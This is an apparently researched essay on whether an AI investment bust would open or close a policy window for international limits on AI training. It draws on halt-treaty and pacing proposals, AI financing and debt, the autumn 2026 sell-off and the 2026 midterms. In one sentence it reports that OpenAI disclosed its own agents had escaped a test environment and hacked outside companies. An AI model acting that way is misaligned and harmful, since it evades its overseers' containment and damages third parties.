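# Whether an AI investment bust would open or close a window for international limits on AI

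## What is meant by a bust, a window and an international limit

Training the most capable AI models takes very large sums of money, much of it from investors and lenders. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, need thousands of chips, and data centres to hold them. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, pay for much of the building. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026) put the planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion. An AI investment bust would be a sharp and lasting fall in this funding. Researchers, legislators and some heads of AI companies have proposed international limits on AI, meaning commitments between states that restrict how far or how fast anyone develops it. The question is whether a bust would make such a commitment easier or harder to reach.

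On one view, a bust would open a policy window, a short period in which governments can adopt a measure that was not politically feasible before. AI companies would have less money and less standing to resist limits. Governments would also give up less by restricting an industry that was already shrinking.

On the opposing view, a bust would close the window. Chips and data centres that were already paid for would stand idle, and companies deep in debt would need better models to win customers back. Governments that had rescued those companies would have their own reasons to want them to grow.

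### Four events that people call a bust

People use "bust" for four separate events: share prices fall, lenders stop lending, builders stop building, or the technology disappoints its users. A hypothetical neocloud (a company that rents out AI chips and has usually borrowed heavily to buy them) could face each one separately, through its listed shares, its loan from a private fund, its half-built data centre and its few hundred customers.

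- Interest rates rise and a third comes off the share price. The loan contract stands, the builders turn up on Monday, and the customers notice nothing.
- The private fund loses money on office buildings and declines to renew the loan. The neocloud carries on out of its rental income, and shareholders, who expect another lender to come along, stay put.
- The electricity company postpones the new site's connection by two years. Work stops there, although investors and lenders would happily pay for more of it.
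- The customers find that the models they run on the chips save them no money. But they have signed three-year contracts, so for a while nothing else changes.

In practice, one of these events often leads to the next. An investment bust is a lasting decline in share prices, credit and construction together, while a fall in share prices alone is a correction. In early December 2026, it was too soon to say which of the two the autumn's sell-off in AI shares and debt would become.

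Disappointment with the technology could cause a bust, but lenders could also lose confidence while models go on improving, because a technology can work and still not repay its investors in time. The cause matters a good deal for the politics, since the danger that motivates most proposals for limits would recede only if models stopped improving. Ramzanali cites an estimate from J.P. Morgan analysts that the industry would need $650 billion of revenue a year to justify the $5 trillion of building they expect over five years; consultants at Bain put the necessary revenue at $2 trillion. OpenAI took in $13 billion and Anthropic $4 billion in 2025, though by March 2026 each was reporting revenue at an annual rate of about $19 billion. The threefold gap between the two estimates suggests that nobody knows how much revenue is needed, so investors could decide that AI will fall short without changing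 their minds about what it can do.

### Sector busts and economy-wide crashes

How far a bust spreads depends on who bears the losses. In a sector bust, they fall mainly on AI firms and their investors. Ramzanali expects that hyperscalers would then pay more to borrow, halt data centre projects, dismiss staff and cut research. Some of the neoclouds and construction firms that depend on their spending would fail, and the shares of many more would plunge. The precedent is the collapse of internet companies after 2000. The index for the Nasdaq exchange, where most of them traded, fell about 80% between March 2000 and October 2002, and by mid-2003 some 4,800 of an estimated 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies had disappeared.

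An economy-wide crash spreads through lenders and households to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. The 2008 crash spread in the same way. Nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs, 10 million lost their homes, and household wealth fell by $17 trillion, or 26%, from its peak. The US government responded with trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases. Such measures are a rescue when they keep a failing firm or its lenders going.

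Ramzanali thinks an AI bust could resemble the 2008 financial crisis, for two main reasons. The first is scale. Seven technology companies that rely on the AI boom make up 35% of the US stock market, and AI-related investment accounted for over 90% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. The second is how companies finance the building. Private credit funds lend to data-centre projects with money that comes partly from pensions, life insurance and retirement accounts, and chipmakers and cloud companies own stakes in the developers that buy from them, so trouble at one company quickly spreads to the others. Both are good reasons, but Ramzanali is arguing that Congress should prepare for a crash, and the paper leans towards the severe outcome. The two kinds of bust can also overlap, as in March 2001, when the United States went into recession in the middle of the dot-com bust,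 which is now generally classed as a sector bust.

The distinction still matters because the two would give governments different problems. After a sector bust, ministers would have to decide what to do about an industry. In an economy-wide crash, they would have to deal with banks, jobs and mortgages first, which would leave them less time for a treaty on AI training.

### How a policy window opens and closes

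The idea of a policy window comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington to find out why some ideas suddenly get attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three things have to coincide: officials must recognise a problem, somebody must have a worked-out proposal ready, and the politics must be favourable, which depends on elections, the public mood and the strength of organised interests. Each of the three changes largely independently of the others, so they seldom coincide.

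A disaster or an election usually opens the window. The proposal has to exist already, because there will be no time to write one. Ramzanali likewise assumes that after a crash Congress acts in a rush and shelves any reform that takes long to work out.

Kingdon also described how windows close. The event that opened one may drop out of the news, sympathetic officials may leave office, advocates may fail and give up, or no usable proposal may turn up. A window can also close because legislators have passed something and feel they have dealt with the matter. This may be the most important case for AI, because a weak measure can close the window before a strong one passes.

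Kingdon studied a single government. An international limit needs favourable politics in at least two countries at about the same time, which is much harder to achieve.

### What states could agree to limit

A halt treaty is an international limit that forbids training AI above a set level until agreed conditions are met. The most complete proposal for one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The draft treaty would keep the ban in place until developers can build superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) without catastrophic risk, which Scher and colleagues accept could take decades.

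They set the level in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The total number used in a training run is a measure of its size.

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty would prohibit training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval and would train under monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train freely.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times their proposed ceiling. They set the limits low as a precaution, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and because algorithms improve every year, getting more capability from the same amount of computing. They would also restrict some research because of these algorithmic improvements.

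The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council. Member states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory on, and monitor their use. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would achieve little, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. They also concede that the treaty would cost industry and financial markets money, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

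A pacing agreement would slow frontier development without stopping it. Proposals for this kind of limit are newer and much looser. On 28 July 2026, a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared with the signatures of more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories wrote that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. The blogger thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and they left open when the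 tools should be used.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing down and set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Only the last step could produce a limit between rival states, and Amodei hedged it ("to the extent this is possible"). He would also keep advanced chips out of China throughout, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, which is awkward to combine with asking for China's cooperation.

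At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law under which frontier companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power but gives no values for the thresholds. The choice matters for a treaty because an inspector can count chips but needs the developer's cooperation to test what a model can do.

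"Pacing" has no settled meaning yet. Leicht argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knows how to implement it, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first. The think tank IFP also calls the term vague.

A limit of either kind is binding only if it makes someone do less than they would otherwise have done. A treaty signed during a bust could set a ceiling higher than anyone can afford to reach. Such a ceiling would be easy to accept because it would slow nobody down, at least until investment recovered.

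### Measures that are not international limits

A government can regulate AI heavily without limiting its development in this sense. In June 2026 Amodei wanted frontier models to face compulsory testing and auditing, and the authorities to have the power to block a release, according to Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a rule might keep a dangerous model off one country's market while development continued as fast as before everywhere else. The lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI evidently saw this gap. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. But they were appealing to the companies, and a deal among companies is not a commitment between states. Even a total ban can be purely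 domestic. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, but it would apply only under American law.

Financial regulation is even further from an international limit. Ramzanali wants Congress to respond to a crash by curbing circular investment and opaque debt, separating AI developers from data-centre owners, and turning stranded data centres into a public cloud. None of these measures would cap a training run, and the public cloud would keep the chips in use.

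The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, meets none of the definition's conditions. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It has four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no law, common auditor or single method of testing. No other state is a party to it, and none of the four layers requires a company to reduce or slow its training.

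### What each answer has to assume

Of Kingdon's three conditions, the autumn of 2026 had a widely recognised problem and policy proposals, but the politics were hostile. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed in July that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. The halt treaty existed as a full draft, and pacing as a sketch. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that Trump replied to Amodei's September essay that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". There was therefore not much of a window for a bust to close, and the argument that a bust would make things worse is mostly about a window that might otherwise have opened later, for example after another incident.

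A bust makes a binding international limit easier to reach if:

1. it takes away enough money, for long enough, to change what frontier developers can do;
2. the industry loses political influence along with the money;
3. limits become cheaper to accept, yet still bind when investment recovers;
4. lawmakers use the opening to restrict AI development, and do not stop at finance;
5. the other states whose agreement is necessary, China above all, come round while the opening lasts.

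A bust makes one harder to reach if:

1. chips and data centres outlive the companies that bought them, and remain useful for frontier training;
2. debt and idle capacity push developers to keep scaling when they might have retrenched;
3. governments rescue AI companies, on terms that reward growth;
4. these pressures outweigh whatever influence the industry has lost.

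## What an AI investment bust would stop and what would survive it

An AI investment bust could help bring about limits only if it cut frontier developers' funding, and the size of the cut would depend on where that funding comes from. In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that the boom ran mainly on equity rather than loans, so a correction need not spread to the financial system, according to a Swedish article, Realtid's *IMF*. In April 2026 the IMF still judged that the effect of an AI slowdown on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October 2026, after the industry had borrowed heavily, the IMF counted an AI correction among the three main risks to world markets.

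### How companies pay for data centres

Ramzanali put the 2026 capital spending of five companies at about $700 billion. The hyperscalers among them still earn plenty from their older businesses, but their free cash flow (the money left after running costs and capital spending) is falling fast, as Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026) reported from the IMF's October stability report. They make up the difference by issuing bonds. Their share of the world's new investment-grade corporate bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, has risen from less than 1% in 2024 to 10% now.

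Morgan Stanley projects nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt for 2026, more than double the year before, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026). A count on 2 December had already passed $500 billion, according to *Oracle Anleihe* (2026), an article on a German shares website.

Oracle, an older software company that now builds data centres, has gone further into debt than most. In its latest reported quarter it invested $28.5 billion but took in only $23.1 billion from its operations, so it needed another $5.4 billion from elsewhere. S&P rates its debt BBB-, one step above junk, according to the article *Oracle Anleihen*. Oracle has also signed leases worth $288 billion that do not yet appear on its balance sheet.

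Borrowers with weaker credit turn to private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. Many of these funds have promised to lend on demand. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, on the IMF's blog, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warned that if credit tightened, many borrowers would ask for this money at once, and the funds might cut off the companies that needed it most.

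Others borrow through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own one project. The vehicle borrows to build a data centre, a cloud company or AI developer rents it, and the rent repays the loan. This keeps the loan off the tenant's balance sheet. The lenders have a claim only on that building and its lease, so they could lose money if the tenant stops paying.

Borrowers need revenue to repay all this debt. In March 2026 the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at about 6% of the rate that J.P. Morgan's analysts thought necessary, and Bain's estimate of the revenue needed was three times higher. The 6% figure excludes what hyperscalers earn from AI, and both companies are growing so quickly that it is a poor guide to their position in December. An essay in Persuasion magazine that summer nevertheless argued that spending was pulling further ahead of revenue.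 One of its writers helped oversee the 2008 bank rescue for Congress, and the essay urges regulators to act early, so it makes the pessimistic case as strongly as it can.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

In a circular deal, a company invests in a business that has agreed to buy from it. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer promises to buy $30 billion of chips. The chipmaker can show its shareholders a fuller order book. The developer has a famous backer and a supply of chips, so lenders offer it more money. None of this is improper, and if the developer gets enough paying customers, it can pay both the chipmaker and its lenders.

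Vamvakidis and Wu give the IMF's count of 14 such deals since 2023, in which investors put about $300 billion of equity into AI firms. The deals also involved $650 billion of debt, and the firms promised $1.4 trillion of future purchases in return. The firms that received the investment owe about $320 billion of the debt, including loans that investors guaranteed and off-balance-sheet debts. The three totals measure different things, so adding them would be a mistake. A handful of financially weak companies made most of the promises behind the $1.4 trillion.

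If the developer in the example failed, the chipmaker would lose its shares, any loans it had made or guaranteed, and the $30 billion of orders, all in the same month. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk". Jason Wu, one of its assistant directors, called it a "triple whammy" (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*).

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has some of the largest exposures. Minevich describes Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus for OpenAI, itself an Nvidia customer, and its agreement to buy whatever capacity the neocloud CoreWeave fails to sell through 2032. Such deals make order books a poor guide to what customers would buy with their own money, though they don't prove that demand is fake.

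### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Chip shares peaked in June, and interest rates rose late in the summer, which hurt the companies that had borrowed most. The Nasdaq reached its record close on 6 October. By 15 October, the cost of insuring US technology companies' debt had also reached a record (Reuters, *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, 2026). Investors wanted protection against defaults by borrowers including CoreWeave and Oracle (DiMauro, *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, 2026).

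After the Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections, investors who expected more trouble over data centres sold AI shares for two days in a row. On 5 November alone the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, which left it nearly 12% below its record, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the capacity that US data centres expect to add in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Here an election moved the markets, which is the reverse of the order in the argument that a bust would open a policy window.

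On 12 November Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned after 33 years. By 18 November the company's market value was nearly $2 trillion below its October record. Shares jumped when Huang returned on 23 November, but they were falling again the next day.

On 25 November the Nasdaq fell by as much as 4.5% before closing 0.6% down, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos*. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's biggest companies, was briefly 20% below its record. S&P put Nvidia's AA credit rating on negative watch, meaning it might lower the rating. It cited the weakness in management that the Huang episode had exposed, so the watch is little evidence about demand for chips.

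The debt market gave more reason for concern that day. Westbrook and Shankar reported for Reuters that default insurance cost 356 basis points for Oracle, 501 for SoftBank (a Japanese investment group that owns part of OpenAI) and 1,314 for CoreWeave. SoftBank's shares fell 14% and were heading for their worst month since the dot-com collapse of 2000. CoreWeave's notes due in 2031, which it had sold in April, traded near 72 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price would earn almost 18% a year if CoreWeave paid in full.

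Shares then recovered part of their losses. Nvidia's share price had nearly halved since 6 October, according to HeadTopics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*, but by 1 December it had recovered to about 34% below its record. The Nasdaq closed at 24,689.01 on 2 December, up 6.2% for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026). But the price of insuring Oracle's debt reached a record 371 basis points on 30 November, compared with roughly 200 in the 2008 crisis.

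### What the price of default insurance means

The insurance is a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly premium, which traders call the spread and quote in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If the company defaults on its debt, the seller covers the loss. At 1,314 basis points, insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt cost $13.14 a year.

To turn this price into a probability, ask how often CoreWeave would have to default for the seller to break even. Lenders usually recover something from a bankrupt company, and traders conventionally assume 40 cents on the dollar, so the seller stands to lose the other 60. If the company defaults at a steady rate *h* per year, the seller expects to lose 0.6 × *h* a year on each dollar it insures, and collects 0.1314. The two are equal when *h* is 0.1314 / 0.6, or 0.219. The chance of getting through *T* years at that rate without a default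 is exp(−*h* × *T*), which gives:

probability of default = 1 − exp(−spread × years / (1 − recovery))

= 1 − exp(−0.1314 × 5 / 0.6) = 1 − exp(−1.095) ≈ 0.67

So the price implies about a two-thirds chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years. Westbrook and Shankar give 68%. Applying the same formula to the other two prices from 25 November gives much lower probabilities.

| Company | Spread (basis points) | Yearly cost of insuring $100 of debt | Implied chance of default within five years |
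|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,314 | $13.14 | 67% |
| SoftBank | 501 | $5.01 | 34% |
| Oracle | 356 | $3.56 | 26% |

These percentages are calculated from a market price, which can hold even if nobody believes them. House insurance works the same way. The premium exceeds the expected cost of fires because the insurer charges for taking on the risk, so anyone who estimated the frequency of fires from the premium would get too high a number. A bank that has lent CoreWeave a lot of money may be happy to pay more for protection than its expected loss. When many lenders want protection at once and few people will sell it, the spread rises even if nobody has learned anything new about the company.

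The recovery rate is a guess as well. The same spread would imply a 56% chance of default if lenders got back 20 cents on the dollar, and 81% if they got back 60 cents. The spreads are better evidence of which borrowers investors trust least than of how many will fail.

### The case that there is no bust

Many investors kept buying. The asset manager BlackRock raised its recommendation on US shares after the sell-off, and Amazon sought to borrow $13 billion through notes that convert into shares, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Anthropic had sold its shares to the public at $83 in November. The price dropped to about $74 on the 25th, then closed at $110.76 on 1 December. By then the S&P 500 index traded at about 17 times its companies' expected earnings, the lowest multiple since 2023, so investors who believed the earnings forecasts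 could consider it cheap.

Sales were growing too. Oracle expected its cloud revenue to rise by 65% to 71% in the quarter ending 30 November. Dell, which makes servers for AI, had raised its annual forecasts for the third time that year. A frontier developer had just signed a $7.2 billion lease with Hut 8, a data-centre company. Nvidia's finance chief said that its growth plans remained intact.

Much of this is the same money, though, because a hyperscaler's chip purchase appears as a cost in its own accounts and as profit in Nvidia's. By some estimates, Nvidia and the memory-chip maker Micron supplied a third of the S&P 500's profit growth in the third quarter. That growth would disappear if the hyperscalers stopped buying. What people and businesses outside the industry pay to use AI would be better evidence, and that evidence is mixed. In March, Anthropic's annualized revenue was nearly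 five times its revenue for all of 2025. But by the summer Uber and Walmart were limiting their employees' use of AI, according to Persuasion, and developers were offering discounts of up to 75%.

The events up to 2 December look like a correction in share prices along with a shortage of credit for the weakest borrowers. Companies were still signing leases, and Oracle could still raise $20 billion in early November, although it had to offer 7% to 8.65% interest on the new bonds. A bust could still come later. Persuasion points out that the subprime mortgage bubble burst in the summer of 2007, more than a year before the full crisis.

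### Who would run out of money first

Investors distinguished sharply between borrowers over the three months to 2 December. *Oracle Anleihe* cites an analysis of 110 bonds that measured how much the extra yield over safer debt had risen for each group of borrowers.

| Borrower | Median rise in extra yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 5.57 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
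| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Large cloud companies | 0.18 |

Neoclouds would probably fail first. CoreWeave has liabilities of about $50 billion, of which $4.4 billion fall due by the end of 2026 and $6.2 billion in 2027, according to *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* (2026), an article on a German shares site. A company in this position normally repays old loans with new ones. CoreWeave's bonds now yield roughly 17.5%, and at that rate, refinancing just the 2027 repayments would cost nearly $1.1 billion a year in interest. CoreWeave could get into trouble without losing any customers if nobody would lend to it at a rate it could afford. Nvidia's promise to buy its unsold capacity helps, as long as Nvidia itself is doing well.

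Owners of single data centres come next, especially those with no tenant or no electricity. Bonds from one such owner, Edged Compute, yield about 13%. Minevich expects a wave of distressed projects, but not until 2028 to 2031.

Oracle is harder to classify. It has a large business outside AI, and on 20 November it said its contract with OpenAI was fully financed. But OpenAI, which loses money, accounts for half of Oracle's order backlog, according to HeadTopics' *オラクルのCDS過去最高、OpenAI依存と電力不足で財務リスク顕在化*. If S&P lowered Oracle's rating by one step, some bond funds would have to sell its debt because their rules forbid holding junk bonds.

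The failure of OpenAI would probably do the most damage. Oracle is counting on rent from OpenAI, SoftBank owns part of it, and Nvidia has guaranteed its leases. OpenAI can survive years of losses if investors keep covering them, but CNA reported fears that investors were becoming less willing to do so. Anthropic did raise money from the public the week before many large AI companies' shares fell to their lowest prices in a year.

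Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft would have to build less and disappoint their shareholders, but they could stay in business without borrowing. State-backed developers, such as some in China and the Gulf, would depend more on government budgets than on bond sales. They are vulnerable too, since Vamvakidis and Wu warn that indebted governments have much less room than before to support their economies.

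Estimates differ on how far the losses would spread beyond the industry. In one IMF scenario, a reversal of AI investment lowers world output by up to 0.4% by 2028, which is closer to a sector bust than to the 2008 financial crisis. Persuasion says AI-focused companies make up 45% of the value of the S&P 500 and compares the danger to the railway crash of 1873 and the long depression after it. The scenario is not the IMF's central forecast, and a model of lost investment can easily miss a panic among lenders. In a separate IMF stress test, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with too little capital, up from 18% a year earlier.

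### What would happen to frontier training

Developers use their chips both to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. Running finished models brings in money right away, while a training run costs money now and earns it back later, if at all. A developer that could no longer raise funds would therefore have good reason to cut training first and keep selling access to the models it already had.

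It could not do so for long. Persuasion describes the leading models as very similar in capability and quality, so a developer that stopped improving its own would soon have to compete on price alone, against companies that give large discounts. An independent developer in this position might sell itself to a hyperscaler or look for a government contract. A later section considers whether debt and idle equipment would instead make developers train more.

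A bust would likely leave fewer frontier developers, with training concentrated in companies that have other income. Those companies would probably train less often, or take smaller steps from one model to the next, because their shareholders would be scrutinizing spending. This would slow AI development without coming close to stopping it, and the companies that survived would be the ones best able to resume the race when funding returned.

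How much a bust would slow AI development depends on why investors pulled out. The IMF sees "growing evidence" that AI capabilities may need less investment than people expected, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. If better algorithms let developers train a given model on a fifth of the chips, data-centre owners who had planned for more demand could go bankrupt while AI was still progressing rapidly. That kind of bust should alarm anyone worried about the technology, because more companies could then afford to train dangerous models. A bust that began because models had stopped improving would slow frontier training far more.

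### Whether enough computing power is already paid for

Even a severe bust might hardly matter for several years, because companies may already have funded enough computing power to keep progress going. Most of the year's half-trillion dollars of borrowing took place before the sell-off deepened in November. Even the pessimistic forecast reported by Hindustan Times, from a fund manager at Gabelli, has hyperscalers' capital spending peaking in 2027 and declining only in 2028.

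The number of chips in use can also keep growing after spending falls. Suppose every chip lasts exactly five years, the maximum Persuasion gives for an AI chip. If companies buy 100 units in the first year, then 200, 400, 700 and 700, they have 2,100 running. If purchases then halve to 350 a year, the total still rises to 2,350 the next year and 2,500 the year after, because only 100 and then 200 old units wear out.

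- After one year the fleet has grown to 2,350, because only the first 100 units have worn out.
- After two years it reaches 2,500.
- In the third year 400 units wear out and the fleet begins to shrink.

Even if companies bought nothing for two years, they would still have 1,800 units, more than the 1,400 they had a year before the bust. Real chips also improve, so each replacement does more work than the chip it replaces.

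But people use "funded" loosely. A chip that is paid for and running will survive its owner's bankruptcy. A building with a loan and no electricity may never open. For example, Oracle's huge site in New Mexico has no power yet, and the state's next governor has promised to pause large data-centre projects. The least secure commitments are purchases that AI companies have promised to make with money they still have to raise, and these make up much of the IMF's $1.4 trillion.

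A larger fleet does not guarantee larger training runs either. Developers have relied on much more computing power for each new generation of models, but the made-up fleet grows by only 12% in the year after the bust, down from 50% in the year before it. A company could still run a bigger training job by taking chips away from paying customers. Alphabet could afford that for a while, but a developer that depends on subscription revenue could not.

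The claim holds for the first year or two, mainly for the richest companies. After that, it depends on how long investors stay away. In the example, a chip shortage would not start to limit training across the industry until about the third year, and the Nasdaq took two years and seven months to reach its low after March 2000.

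## Whether a bust would weaken the industry's political influence

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, which trains new researchers, has argued since 2024 that an AI crash would be one of the best chances anyone will get to restrict the industry. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a forum thread from that year, he asked what readers would do with a lull in lobbying, and suggested using it to secure controls on large models and international treaties. He set out the argument more fully in October 2024. It has four steps:

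1. Investors stop paying for AI, and the companies run short of money.
2. Journalists who used to admire the companies turn on them, and the public gets angry about the waste and the harm.
3. Executives are busy keeping their companies alive, so they lose political sway and fight restrictions badly.
4. Groups with separate complaints, such as environmentalists, artists, mistreated workers and experts on deepfakes, join forces for long enough to win restrictions.

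The restrictions he had in mind were limits on computing power, curbs on data scraping, protection for workers and product liability. He conceded that rules aimed at artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would be harder to pass, because the public would have stopped believing in it.

In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025), Ellen argued that people who work on AI safety would be badly placed to lead a protest because they had made themselves advisers inside institutions, and that donors should therefore fund a movement outside the field. One reader, Seth Herd, replied that the post never explained how anyone would take advantage of a crash.

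In October 2024 he put the chance of a crash within five years at over 80%, defining a crash as a large fall in both AI investment and share prices that lasted at least three months. He raised the estimate to 90%, cut it to 80% in November and 40% in February 2025, and later raised it to 70%. He made the cuts because of American politics. He thought the incoming Trump administration was so close to tech investors that it would back AI whether or not anybody needed it, and in February he wrote that he had underestimated how fast tech leaders were exerting influence. This weakens the argument more than Ellen acknowledges, because if the industry's friends in government are strong enough to prevent a crash, they will presumably still be in government if one happens anyway.

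### What the industry's influence consists of

The industry's political influence has at least five parts, and a bust would affect each differently, but Ellen treats that influence as something that ends when the money runs out.

A bust would reduce campaign and lobbying money less than one might expect, because politics costs far less than data centres. Leading the Future, the main political committee opposed to strict AI regulation, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That is less than 0.01% of the $700 billion that five companies planned to invest that year. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who would lose a good deal of money in a bust but remain very rich.

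Funding for the campaign to regulate AI may be more exposed to a bust than its opponents' funding. Public First Action, which campaigns for more oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). A bust that ruined Anthropic would badly hurt the campaign for regulation.

A bust would leave the industry with fewer jobs to promise, but jobs and local taxes matter most in the places that already have them. Residents of a town with a half-finished data centre would have good reason to want it finished, and they would tell their representatives so.

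Many voters own AI shares through their pensions, and a bust would shrink those holdings and give their owners a reason to want prices back up. In Hendrix (2025), *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, the economist Ryan Cummings predicted that the Trump administration would try to revive share prices first and help households second.

A bust would take away most of the industry's claim to be driving economic growth. When AI investment accounts for nearly all of that growth, as it did in the first half of 2025, any politician who restricts AI risks being blamed for a recession. That risk would be much smaller after a bust confined to the AI sector. In an economy-wide crash, politicians could again be reluctant to restrict AI, because when millions of people are out of work, ministers don't like to hold back any industry that might hire them.

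The industry's national security argument would probably survive a bust, because American officials describe AI as a contest with China, and a fall in the Nasdaq wouldn't end that contest. The journalist Brian Merchant, another of Hendrix's guests, noted that the US government had already taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, and thought it could do something similar for OpenAI. If American developers were failing while China kept funding its own, lobbyists for the American companies would have a stronger national security argument than they had during the boom.

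### The 2026 midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 are useful evidence because the industry did badly in them while it was still rich. The Nasdaq had reached its record four weeks earlier. The two biggest AI political networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped, according to an Intercept analysis summarised by HR NEWS in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The Intercept says they held back because they saw how the public felt about data centres and AI.

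Leading the Future won its most famous victory in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But so many OpenAI employees objected that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway later said he would not give again.

NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future supported, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The comparison overstates Leading the Future's success because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Winners also do not always do what their donors hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the committee's funders oppose.

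*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents the election results as a warning to politicians who side with the industry. Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, and they lost nearly every statewide race. But Democrats were winning all over the country, including in places where AI was a minor issue, which weakens this interpretation.

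The local votes on data centres are clearer evidence, because voters were deciding on the industry itself. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures in ten states, and voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Other trackers list a few more. Campaigners estimated that the industry and its allies outspent them by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

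The exception was Harwood, a town of about 800 people in North Dakota, where three-quarters of voters rejected a measure to slow such projects. Thornton and Ford report in *US midterms* that the company had started building in 2025, less than a month after residents learned of the plan. A councilman said the measure could cost the town tax revenue, and the chamber of commerce warned of higher taxes. Harwood is one small town, but its vote suggests that a data centre is hardest to oppose once construction has begun.

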